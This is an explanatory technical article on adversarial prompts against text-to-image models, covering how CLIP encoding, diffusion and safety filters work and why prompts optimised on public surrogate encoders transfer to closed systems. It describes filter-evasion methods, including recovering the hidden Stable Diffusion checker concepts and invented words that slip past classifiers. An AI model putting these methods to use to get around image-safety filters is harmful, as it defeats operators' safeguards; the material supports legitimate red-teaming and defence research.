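# Adversarial prompts built on surrogate text encoders and their transfer to closed text-to-image models

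## How an image generator reads a prompt and where its safety filters act

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Two well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released publicly in August 2022, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2, from the same year. In both, a separate network called the text encoder first converts the prompt into lists of numbers, which then guide the generation of the picture. Operators who want to block certain pictures add safety filters, which check the prompt, the finished picture, or both.

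An adversarial prompt is a prompt altered, usually by an automatic search, to make an image generator misbehave. It may lead the generator to draw something its words do not describe, or it may get a picture past filters that should have blocked it. Searching directly on a commercial service is expensive, because the operator charges for pictures and reveals nothing about the system's internals. But many text encoders are public, so an attacker can download one and search on it instead, using it as a surrogate encoder (a local stand-in for the closed system's own). A prompt transfers if it was optimised on one model and also succeeds on another.

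Most published work concerns Stable Diffusion, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The model's code is open, so researchers can examine how it works, and many platforms run it.

### From words to vectors

Early versions of Stable Diffusion pass a prompt, such as "a cat asleep beside a clock tower", to the text encoder of CLIP. OpenAI published CLIP, which pairs a text encoder with an image encoder, in 2021, and Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The text encoder converts the prompt to lower case and splits it into tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. A common word such as "cat" is a single token, while a rare or invented word is split into several, so the encoder accepts any string of letters, including nonsense.

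Each token has a stored vector in a lookup table. A transformer, a network in which the positions of a sequence exchange information, then revises these vectors according to context. In CLIP's text encoder, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. If "cat" comes before "clock tower" in a prompt, the vector for "cat" is therefore unaffected by "clock tower", while the marker that closes the sequence has access to the whole prompt. Adding a word to the end of the prompt changes only the vectors at that word's position and after it.

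What comes out is an embedding, in one of two forms. The generator in Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes the whole sequence, up to 77 positions with 768 numbers each. For comparing texts with pictures, CLIP uses a single summary vector, which it computes from the closing marker. Attack papers often run the two together. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, write the process as

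$$x \sim G\big(F^t(E_\psi(s))\big),$$

where $s$ is the prompt, $E_\psi$ the lookup table, $F^t$ the text encoder, $G$ the generative part and $x$ a picture drawn at random from what $G$ can produce. In this notation one vector stands between text and picture. That is a convenient simplification, but it means that two prompts with similar summary vectors need not steer the generator in the same way.

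### What CLIP's numbers measure

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with their captions, which they gathered from the internet. The text encoder and the image encoder learned together. At each step they embedded a batch of $N$ pictures and $N$ captions, which allows $N \times N$ pairings, only $N$ of them correct. Training pushed up the similarity of the correct pairs and pushed down that of the other $N^2 - N$. With batches of 32,768 pairs, a single step involved about a billion pairings. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of picture $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a scaling factor that the model learns along the way, the quantity to minimise is

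$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for picture $i$, and the second is the probability that it assigns to the right picture for caption $i$. This objective does not directly constrain the vectors of strings that never occur in a caption, and some of those vectors land near the vector for "cat".

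The similarity in question is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Suppose embeddings had two numbers instead of several hundred. Let the caption "a cat on a cushion" have the vector (3, 4), a photograph of a cat (4, 3), and a photograph of a clock tower (4, −3), all of length 5. The cosine is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96 for the caption and the cat, and (12 − 12)/(5 × 5) = 0 for the caption and the tower. Doubling the caption's vector to (6, 8) would change neither cosine.

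Real CLIP values are much lower than 0.96, even for a good match between text and picture. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) compares 61 ways of training a generator. For the ten variants in one of its tables, the average similarity between prompts and the resulting pictures ranges from 0.200 to 0.256, so 0.25 is a respectable score. CLIP similarity also does not always match human judgment. *CRCE* (2025), a paper on removing concepts from generators, reviews findings that CLIP sometimes gives low similarity to things a person would call alike and high similarity to things a person would call different.

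### From vectors to a picture

Stable Diffusion was developed from the latent diffusion model that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and restore images, shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight, so a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers in each cell. The model generates the image entirely on this grid rather than working on pixels directly.

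During training, the developers add random noise $\epsilon$ to the compressed version of a captioned picture, and a denoising network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict that noise from the noisy grid $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the encoded caption $c$. It minimises the average of

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2 .$$

To produce a picture, the system starts from a grid of random noise, predicts the noise, removes some of it, and repeats this for tens of steps or more. The autoencoder's second half then expands the cleaned grid into the finished image. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt yields a different image each time unless the user fixes the random seed.

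The prompt enters at every one of those steps, through cross-attention. Each cell of the grid produces a query vector, each token of the prompt a key vector and a value vector, and the layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. The product $QK^{T}$ scores every cell against every token. The softmax turns a cell's scores into weights that sum to one, and the cell receives the values of the tokens mixed in those proportions. According to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), Stable Diffusion has such layers at four grid sizes, from 64 cells a side down to 8. One can plot the weights as a map, and in an example in *A-STAR* (2023) the maps for "cat" and "bird" cover the parts of the picture where the cat and the bird appear. In the present prompt, the cells that turn into fur presumably give most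 of their weight to "cat".

One more device strengthens the influence of the text. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the system exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + \alpha\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big), \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

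An ordinary setting of $\alpha = 8$ multiplies the difference the prompt makes by eight, whether the prompt is "cat" or a string of stray characters whose vector happens to point in a meaningful direction.

### Which encoder each system uses

In their original experiments, Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the denoising network. The released Stable Diffusion models instead use a pretrained encoder that stayed unchanged during training. Anyone with the same public encoder can therefore compute the exact vectors that the generator receives.

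The developers name the encoders in their own documents. For Stable Diffusion, these are three model cards (CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-4* and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.1* and *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large*) and the paper on the XL version, *SDXL* (2023), by Podell, English and colleagues. For DALL-E 2, the source is *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), by Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues at OpenAI.

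| System | Text encoder | Public? | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Yes | CompVis |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | Yes | Stability AI |
| Stable Diffusion XL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | Yes | Podell and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG and T5-XXL | Yes | Stability AI |
| DALL-E 2 | OpenAI's own CLIP, with a text encoder of 24 layers and width 1,024 | No | Ramesh and colleagues |

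OpenCLIP is an open re-creation of CLIP, and T5 is a Google language model trained on text alone. Labels such as ViT-L/14 describe the image encoder in a CLIP pair, but the text encoder goes by the same name. The attack literature calls DALL-E 2's encoder "ViT-H/16", but that name belongs to its image encoder, which plays no part in reading a prompt. Ramesh and colleagues write that the production version of DALL-E 2 had a modified architecture and longer training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what the commercial service ran.

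DALL-E 2 also turns text into pictures differently. A network called the prior takes the caption and its CLIP text embedding and produces a CLIP *image* embedding, an estimate of how CLIP would encode a matching picture. A diffusion model then generates a picture from that embedding. A second path feeds the caption's tokens directly to the diffusion model, but the DALL-E 2 paper reports that it helped little. CLIP's summary vector is therefore central to DALL-E 2, while in Stable Diffusion 1.4 it is only one influence among many.

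In Stable Diffusion 3.5, by contrast, CLIP supplies only part of the text signal. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), T5 was added because CLIP captures subjects and styles well but handles spatial arrangement and lettering within the image poorly. Esser and colleagues, who designed the Stable Diffusion 3 series, also replaced cross-attention with a joint attention in which text and image positions influence each other. In their experiments, they blanked each of the three text encoders at random in 46.4 percent of training steps, so the generator had to learn to work with any subset of them. A prompt tuned on CLIP alone could therefore still influence such a model, though T5's separate encoding of the same words would counteract some of its effect.

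Other recent generators rely on CLIP even less. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) describes how Flux.1 takes its token-by-token text embeddings from T5 and uses CLIP only for a vector that summarizes the prompt. *DiTailed* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image gets its text embeddings from a model that handles both language and images. Most surrogate-encoder attacks date from the years when CLIP did all the text encoding.

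### Where the filters sit

Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) found no existing classification of safety filters, so *SneakyPrompt* groups them by what they examine. The simplest filter refuses any prompt that contains a word on its list. If an operator banned "cat", the filter would refuse the prompt about the clock tower but allow one about a "kitten", unless that word was also listed. A text classifier can catch a wider range of prompts. It is a language model trained on labelled examples to separate permitted prompts from forbidden ones, and one that Yang and colleagues tested was trained on Reddit posts. Other prompt filters work on embeddings and refuse a prompt whose vector is too close to that of a banned term. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) refines this idea by using a small extra network to reshape CLIP's embedding, then comparing the prompt with whole sets of harmless and harmful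 concepts.

Image filters run after the picture is generated. An image classifier checks the pixels, or CLIP's embedding of them, and does not use the prompt. To test such a filter without offensive material, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on ten kinds of animal and had it block cats and dogs.

The filter that shipped with Stable Diffusion compares a finished picture with stored *text* concepts, which CLIP allows because it embeds both in one space. Its developers did not document it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out its procedure from the source code:

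1. The generator makes the picture.
2. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a vector of 768 numbers.
3. The checker computes the cosine similarity between this vector and each of 17 stored vectors, which are CLIP text embeddings of forbidden concepts.
4. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If the picture exceeds any of them, the user gets a black image.

The checker also stores three concepts that describe children. If a picture comes close to one of them, the checker lowers its thresholds by 0.01, which makes it stricter.

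If the operator stored the embedding of a harmless concept such as "cat" with a threshold of 0.20, a close-up of a cat might score 0.25 and turn black. The sleeping cat beside the tower might score 0.21 and also turn black, but if the tower, a market square and a crowd filled most of the frame, the score could fall to 0.18 and the picture would go through. The image embedding sums up the whole scene, so every unrelated detail pulls it away from the stored concept. Rando and colleagues found this weakness in the real checker, but when Yang and colleagues tested prompts of that sort, they got past the checker only 23.51 percent of the time.

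The developers had published the 17 vectors without the words behind them, to spare users the explicit terms. Rando and colleagues ran a long list of words through the same public encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, and looked for vectors identical to the stored ones, which took about a minute on one graphics card. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two, with similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. All 17 referred to nudity or sex, so the checker did not filter violence. It also blocked harmless images, rejecting 8 of 15 that showed Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz instead. According to the supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), that paper left the checker out of its measurements because the checker had a high rate of false alarms.

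### The whole system as a function

Put together, a filtered generator takes a prompt $p$ and some starting noise $z$, and returns either a block or an image. With $E$ for the text encoder, $G$ for the rest of the generator, and filters $F_{\text{text}}$ and $F_{\text{image}}$ that equal 1 when they object,

$$S(p,z) = \begin{cases} \text{block} & \text{if } F_{\text{text}}(p)=1 \ \text{ or } \ F_{\text{image}}\big(G(E(p),z)\big)=1,\\[2pt] G(E(p),z) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

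An operator may leave out either filter. A user who meets a block often cannot tell which of them objected.

Attackers differ in how much of this function they can inspect. With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can send a prompt and receive $S(p,z)$, but cannot see embeddings or gradients. In a query-free attack, the attacker composes the prompt entirely on a surrogate encoder and sends nothing to the target until the prompt is ready. The surrogate may be identical to the target's encoder, as with Stable Diffusion 1.4, or only related to it, as with DALL-E 2, in which case the attack relies on the two encoders being similar.

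Researchers label these attacks differently. Zhang and colleagues' survey classifies QF-Attack, a query-free method that Zhuang, Zhang and Liu published in 2023, as a white-box attack because the attacker has full access to the text encoder. Yang, Bai and colleagues describe the same setting as an open CLIP model attached to a generator that the attacker can neither see nor query. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second is more informative about what such an attack would take in practice.

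### What counts as success, and how papers measure it

Yang, Hui and colleagues call a prompt adversarial only in relation to a source prompt that the system blocks. The filters must let the new prompt and its picture pass, and the picture must still show what the source prompt described. If cats are forbidden, a nonsense word that produces an empty cushion gets past the filters but is not adversarial, because the picture has no cat. Some attackers have no filter to get past and only want to change the picture, for instance by removing the cat from a scene of a cat beside a tower. Their attack succeeds if the picture departs from its prompt in the way they intended.

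The bypass rate is the share of adversarial prompts that pass the filters, though some papers, including SneakyPrompt, count a pass only if the image keeps the intended meaning. The attack success rate is the share of source prompts for which the attacker gets past the filters and obtains the intended content. If an attacker writes two adversarial versions of each of 50 source prompts about cats, and 80 of the resulting 100 prompts pass but only 60 produce a cat, the bypass rate is 80 percent on the looser definition and 60 percent on the stricter one. If those 60 successes come from 40 different source prompts, the attack success rate is 40 out of 50, which is also 80 percent, but only by coincidence. A prompt that worked once may fail with new starting noise, so Yang, Hui and colleagues distinguish prompts for a single use from prompts that someone saves and reuses.

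To judge without human raters whether an adversarial prompt's image keeps the source prompt's meaning, papers mostly use the CLIP score. This is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a text and an image, usually the source prompt and the image generated from the adversarial prompt. The attacker can't make the more direct comparison between two images because the system blocks the source prompt and so produces no image from it.

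FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two *sets* of images. A vision network converts every image into a vector of features, and each set is then summarised by the mean $\mu$ of its vectors and their covariance $\Sigma$, a table of how the features vary together. The distance is

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

where Tr adds up the diagonal of the table. Identical statistics give 0, and larger values mean less similar sets. The result depends on the reference set. Yang, Hui and colleagues used 1,000 images from an unfiltered Stable Diffusion as one reference and 40,000 real photographs as another. It depends on the vision network too, and Esser and colleagues replaced the usual one with CLIP. An FID of 50 in one paper therefore cannot be set beside an FID of 50 in another without checking both choices.

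FID and CLIP score do not follow human judgement closely. Podell and colleagues asked users to pick the best picture from four systems. The full version of Stable Diffusion XL won 48.44 percent of the choices and Stable Diffusion 1.5 won 7.91 percent, yet neither metric reflected the improvement. CLIP score has a further drawback for evaluating attacks. If an attacker uses CLIP both to search and to grade the result, the score partly measures how well the search went.

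Perplexity concerns the prompt alone, and states how unlikely a text looks to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

If the model gives each token in turn a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If each probability is one in ten thousand, as it might be for a string of random fragments, the perplexity is 10,000. An operator can refuse prompts above some perplexity limit, which blocks gibberish but not fluent adversarial prompts.

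## Why a prompt tuned on one text encoder can work on another

An attacker who tunes a prompt on a public encoder expects a closed system to process that prompt in much the same way. This expectation is more reliable for some uses of the public encoder than for others, and papers often use it for more than one purpose.

### Three uses of a public encoder

In the easiest case, the public encoder is an exact copy of the target's own, as with Stable Diffusion 1.4, so nothing has to transfer between encoders. But the attacker still doesn't know the rest of the generator, and this limits how often the prompts work. In *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024) used the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and treated everything behind it as closed. They added one to five words to harmless prompts to make the generator draw something else, such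 as a tractor, a pizza or a panda. Of all these prompts, 21.8 percent produced the new object in at least one of ten pictures. Among the prompts that CLIP classified under the new object, the figure was 66.9 percent. Matching the new object in the encoder therefore helps a lot, but about a third of the matching prompts still failed. Prompts tuned on an approximation of the encoder would probably do no better at the same task.

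The public encoder may instead approximate one that the attacker cannot inspect. DALL-E 2's text encoder is closed, so Yang and colleagues, who built SneakyPrompt, substituted the public CLIP ViT-L/14 and assumed that prompts transfer between CLIP models. If that assumption holds, an attacker can finish a prompt offline, but otherwise a prompt optimized on the public encoder may fail on DALL-E 2.

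An attacker can also use a public encoder to score the target's output. Suppose an operator has banned pictures of cats. The attacker sends a candidate prompt to the target and computes the CLIP score of the returned picture against the words "a cat on a cushion". If the score rises as the attacker tries new prompts, the search is making progress. CLIP has to score pictures reasonably well, but it doesn't have to resemble the target's encoder, so the procedure would work even on a generator that contained no CLIP.

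A surrogate tests transfer between encoders only when it is used as an approximation of the target's encoder, which makes some well-known results harder to interpret. SneakyPrompt relies on the stated assumption about CLIP models, but its search also sends candidates to DALL-E 2 and scores the returned images. Its success there is weak evidence that the two encoders agree, because feedback from the target could have corrected for any disagreement. A clean test requires a query-free attack on a system whose encoder differs from the surrogate.

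### A simple case with numbers

Two text encoders can agree on the distances between all prompts and still give every prompt a different vector. CLIP's training loss depends on its text and image vectors only through the dot products between them, so rotating all the vectors together leaves the loss unchanged. Two training runs can therefore end up with different coordinates. This does not hurt the attacker, who compares prompts only within one encoder, because a rotation preserves all distances.

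As an illustration, suppose that the target's embedding $g(p)$ of any prompt $p$ equals a rotation $Q$ of the surrogate's embedding $f(p)$ plus an error of limited length:

$$g(p) = Q f(p) + r(p), \qquad \|r(p)\| \le e.$$

Let $p$ be the source prompt "a cat on a cushion" and $q$ an adversarial prompt that lies at distance $d$ from it in the surrogate. In the target, the difference between the two is

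$$g(p) - g(q) = Q\big(f(p) - f(q)\big) + r(p) - r(q).$$

The rotated part still has length $d$, and each error adds at most $e$, so the distance in the target is at most $d + 2e$. For vectors of length 1, a distance $D$ corresponds to a cosine of $1 - D^2/2$. With $d = 0.3$, the two prompts have a cosine of 0.955 in the surrogate. If each error is at most 0.1, their distance in the target is at most 0.5 and their cosine is at least 0.875. If each error can be as large as 0.4, the upper bound on the distance rises to 1.1 and the lower bound on the cosine falls to 0.395.

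The guarantee is pessimistic because it allows for the two errors to point in exactly opposite directions along the line that separates the prompts. In a space of several hundred dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so unrelated errors combine according to the Pythagorean theorem and the distance is about $\sqrt{d^2 + 2e^2}$.

| Length of each error, $e$ | Guaranteed cosine in the target | Approximate cosine if the errors are unrelated |
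|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.945 |
| 0.2 | 0.755 | 0.915 |
| 0.4 | 0.395 | 0.795 |

With an error of 0.4, the guarantee no longer holds, but transfer should still work fairly well in the unrelated case. A prompt picked at random from those near "a cat on a cushion" in the surrogate would probably be near it in the target as well.

Prompts with nearby embeddings do not always produce similar pictures. In their work on multi-modal vulnerability, Yang and colleagues filled 100 sentence templates with the subjects cat, dog, bird and person and embedded the resulting 400 prompts with the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The embeddings of prompts about different subjects were mixed together, but the pictures generated from those prompts clustered neatly by subject when embedded with CLIP's image encoder. "A cat is sitting on a bench in a park" can lie close to the same sentence about a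 dog because the text embedding also reflects the bench and the park. A small distance $d$ therefore doesn't help an attacker if the adversarial prompt matches the target's setting but not its subject.

### Search favours the surrogate's mistakes

An attacker's search tries many candidate prompts and keeps the one that scores best on the surrogate. A candidate can score well because it resembles "cat" in both encoders, or because the surrogate overestimates the resemblance. The search favors both kinds of candidate because the surrogate's score doesn't distinguish them.

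A toy calculation shows how much a surrogate can overrate the candidate it scores highest. Suppose that a candidate's score on the surrogate is its real similarity to "cat" in the target plus an error. Let the similarity and the error vary independently across strings, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and let the errors average zero. The best of 1,000 candidates will then score about 0.46 above the average string. Since real similarity and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, each accounts for half of this lead, or 0.23. The surrogate therefore overestimates the chosen string's similarity by about 0.23, even though its errors average zero across all strings. With a million candidates, the lead grows to about 0.69 and the error to 0.34.

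In this example longer searches still help, because real similarity grows along with the error. They stop helping if extreme errors are more common than extreme real similarities, because the best scores are then nearly all error. This is plausible for strings of stray fragments, since no caption ever tied their vectors to a picture. If so, the right-hand column of the table would be too optimistic for adversarial prompts, because the search favors strings whose errors make them look closer to the source prompt than they are.

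The same statistical effect has distorted research on whether neural networks resemble each other. To compare two networks, researchers often compute a similarity for every pair of layers and report the highest. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that if $M$ pairs of unrelated layers have similarities with mean $\mu$ and fluctuations of size $\sigma$, the expected maximum can be as high as

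$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $C$ is a constant. They filled the layers of two imaginary networks with random numbers and found a higher best match with 128 layers each than with two, although the networks had nothing in common. Adversarial prompts are a different matter, and a gradient search does not draw its candidates independently, so the formula does not carry over directly. The moral does, though: a score that guided a selection overstates the quality of what it selected.

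Li, Wang and Wang, who build such attacks, identify a main weakness of offline methods in *Mind the Gap* (2026): prompts tuned on a single surrogate tend to fit patterns peculiar to it and transfer badly.

### How alike separately trained encoders are

The simple case assumed that two encoders differ by a rotation and a modest error. For encoders of the CLIP kind there is a theoretical reason to expect something of the sort. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, consider networks that learn by telling observations that occur together from observations paired at random. At the optimum, the dot product of two embeddings equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two observations,

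$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

which measures how much more often $a$ and $b$ occur together than chance would have it. If a kind of picture and a kind of caption go together 100 times as often as chance, the value is about 4.6. This number belongs to the data and not to the network. Two networks that both reach the optimum on the same data must therefore have the same dot products, whatever their architecture.

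Gupta, Kansal and colleagues carried the argument further and tested it on CLIP-type models, which makes their work the closest available evidence on surrogate encoders. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), they prove that the optimum stays the same, up to a constant, even when two developers collect different data from the same world, provided that each developer's selection of pictures does not depend on the captions and vice versa. They also prove that if two models agree on the dot products between images and texts for a modest set of sufficiently varied examples, and all vectors have length 1, a single rotation relates the models, and it is the same rotation for images and for texts. (If the models have different numbers of dimensions, the map also embeds the smaller space in the larger.)

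Real models meet these conditions only roughly, so Gupta and colleagues measured how well a rotation fits. They used three pairs of models: OpenAI's CLIP and a CLIP that others trained on the public LAION-400M collection, CLIP and SigLIP, and CLIP and FLAVA. For each pair, they embedded photographs of pet breeds in both models, subtracted the mean, and computed the rotation that brought the two sets of vectors closest together. The rotation raised the cosine between the two models' vectors for the same photograph from near zero to roughly 0.8–0.9. Although it was computed from photographs alone, it also brought the models' text vectors much closer together. More flexible maps fitted the photographs more closely but did worse on the texts, which suggests that the rotation captures a real relation between the models rather than an accident of the fit.

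The subtracted mean is harmless to the attacker because it cancels in the difference between two prompts, but the remaining error matters. A cosine of 0.9 between the rotated vector and the true one corresponds to an error of about 0.45, and a cosine of 0.8 to an error of about 0.63. With $d = 0.3$, an error of 0.45 guarantees a cosine of only 0.28 in the target, and an error of 0.63 guarantees nothing useful. If the two prompts' errors are unrelated, the target cosines are about 0.75 and 0.56. These figures are rough because they treat averages for photographs as limits for texts, but they make it fairly clear that no worst-case guarantee explains transfer between real encoders. Transfer has to rely on the two prompts' errors not opposing each other, which an aggressive search makes less likely.

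The similarity may extend beyond models of one kind. Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks with different data, objectives and even input types are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. They give three reasons: few representations are good for many tasks at once, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They measure similarity by embedding the same items in two models, listing each item's ten nearest neighbours in both, and computing the share of neighbours the lists have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks were also more alike. When the researchers compared language and vision models on captions and the matching pictures, better language models were more similar to the vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible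 1. They leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for text in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They say one can learn to translate between two encoders' spaces without a single text embedded in both. Their system, vec2vec, trains on a million embeddings from each encoder, made from different texts, and maps both sets into a common space and back out. During training it has to recover each embedding after a round trip, preserve the distances between embeddings, and produce translations that a second network cannot distinguish from genuine embeddings. In tests between ordinary text encoders, the genuine embedding nearest to the translation, out of 8,192, belonged to the same text 82 to 100 percent of the time.

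The results were far worse with CLIP. Translations into CLIP's space matched the right text at most 35 percent of the time, and translations out of it at most 72 percent. The rate was about zero in both directions for two of the five partner encoders. GTR, a partner derived from T5, reached 13 percent into CLIP's space and 27 percent out of it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses a different version of T5 alongside CLIP, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to expect that a prompt tuned on CLIP will have the same meaning in a T5 encoder's space.

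The experiments also show that a high cosine doesn't guarantee a good match. When Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of medical records from the Granite encoder's space into GTE's, the average cosine to the correct embedding was 0.85, the same as for tweets. Yet the system picked the right tweet 95 percent of the time and the right record 8 percent of the time. Even a matching method that almost never found the right text reached a cosine of 0.85 in GTE's space, presumably because all the embeddings lie close together there. Whether 0.85 is a good score thus depends on how far apart unrelated texts lie in the same space, and the same caution applies to the cosines in the simple case above.

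Later work has narrowed the general hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues corrected the similarity measures for chance by repeatedly shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions and counting only the similarity above what the shuffled data gave. After this correction, measures that depend on all the distances between items mostly stopped rising with model quality. One standard measure's correlation with language-model quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, find that the convergence is not purely local. When they connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links, better models had more links in common. This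 overlap weakened when they required the links to have similar lengths.

In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues object that even the overlap of neighbours depends on a small test. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. With so few items, two models may pick the same neighbour for a photograph of a car simply because the collection contains no other car. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The two models still matched on broad categories but ordered the items within them differently. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues also doubt that results such as vec2vec and the single rotation show convergence at the scale of real data.

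This dispute matters less for surrogate encoders because it is mostly about comparing vision models with language models, whereas an attacker compares one text encoder with another. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection for pairs of models that take the same kind of input, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. Six language models from different families ordered items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The distinction between coarse and fine structure still applies, though. An attacker needs only coarse agreement between the encoders to get any cat, but much finer agreement to get a particular breed in a particular pose. All of these studies also used ordinary pictures and sentences, and many adversarial prompts are not ordinary sentences.

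### Why invented words can have a visual meaning

Some adversarial prompts contain invented words. CLIP's tokenizer splits such a word into fragments, each with a stored vector shaped by training on real captions. If a fragment occurred mostly in bird names, its vector can carry some of that meaning into the invented word. The tokenizer follows fixed rules, so the same string in the same prompt always yields the same embedding. OpenCLIP uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI's CLIP, so Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 split an invented word in the same places. T5 has a different vocabulary and will usually split the word elsewhere.

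The best-known early examples come from DALL-E 2. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022), Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis noticed that the system wrote gibberish when asked for pictures with text in them, and they fed the gibberish back as prompts. The phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. This may be simply because it looks like the Latin name of a species and its first fragments also begin Apodidae and Ploceidae, the families of swifts and weavers.

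In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022), Raphaël Millière made up words by joining pieces of words from several languages. His "uccoisegeljaros" combines parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds (*uccelli*, *oiseaux*, *Vögel*, *pájaros*), and DALL-E 2 drew birds for it. He also made words that only resemble a familiar type of name, as "Apoploe vesrreaitais" does.

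Automatic searches find similar words. When Yang and colleagues added a filter for cats and dogs to DALL-E 2, SneakyPrompt found that "mowwly" could stand in for a cat. The search used feedback from DALL-E 2's own pictures, so the word's success does not show whether the public CLIP would have been enough to find it.

Real words can also evoke a target object through association. Zhang, Wang and Liu removed the words closest to each target object from their search, but it still found "deere", after the manufacturer, for a tractor, "pizz" for a pizza and "spitfire" for a warplane. These associations come from the captions the encoder learned from, and a second encoder that learned from similar captions will probably share them. Accidental arrangements of fragments have no such basis in the captions. If that is right, words of this kind should transfer better than pure gibberish.

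There are good reasons to doubt that invented words have dependable meanings. Daras and Dimakis reported that another of their phrases produced insects in only about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. Critics soon pointed out that adding an ordinary instruction such as "3D render" could make such phrases lose their meaning, as one would expect from an encoder that revises every vector according to context. The published examples are also a handful of successes, which do not show how many strings people tried.

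Chance also affects the result, because each picture starts from fresh noise, so the same embedding can produce different pictures. When Zhang and colleagues added five real English words to each prompt, on a system whose encoder they knew exactly, the intended object appeared in at least one of ten pictures for 35.1 percent of the prompts, but in only 17.9 percent of all the pictures.

### The filter handles the same prompt differently

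If the system has a prompt filter, a prompt must pass it as well as keep its meaning for the generator, and agreement between two text encoders has no direct bearing on whether it will pass. Li and colleagues call the difference between the filter and the generator the filter-generator discrepancy. The filter classifies the prompt as allowed or forbidden, while the generator uses it as a description of what to draw. The two usually tokenize the prompt differently, encode it with different networks, and learn from different training data, and neither is trained to agree with the other.

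Suppose again that an operator bans cats, this time with a text classifier. None of the classifier's training examples contained "mowwly", so it is unlikely to flag the word. The generator's encoder was trained on millions of captions, and its vector for "mowwly" is close enough to the one for "cat" that the generator draws a cat. A filter may also block "the cathedral at dusk" because "cathedral" begins with "cat", a word on its list, even though no generator would draw a cat for that prompt.

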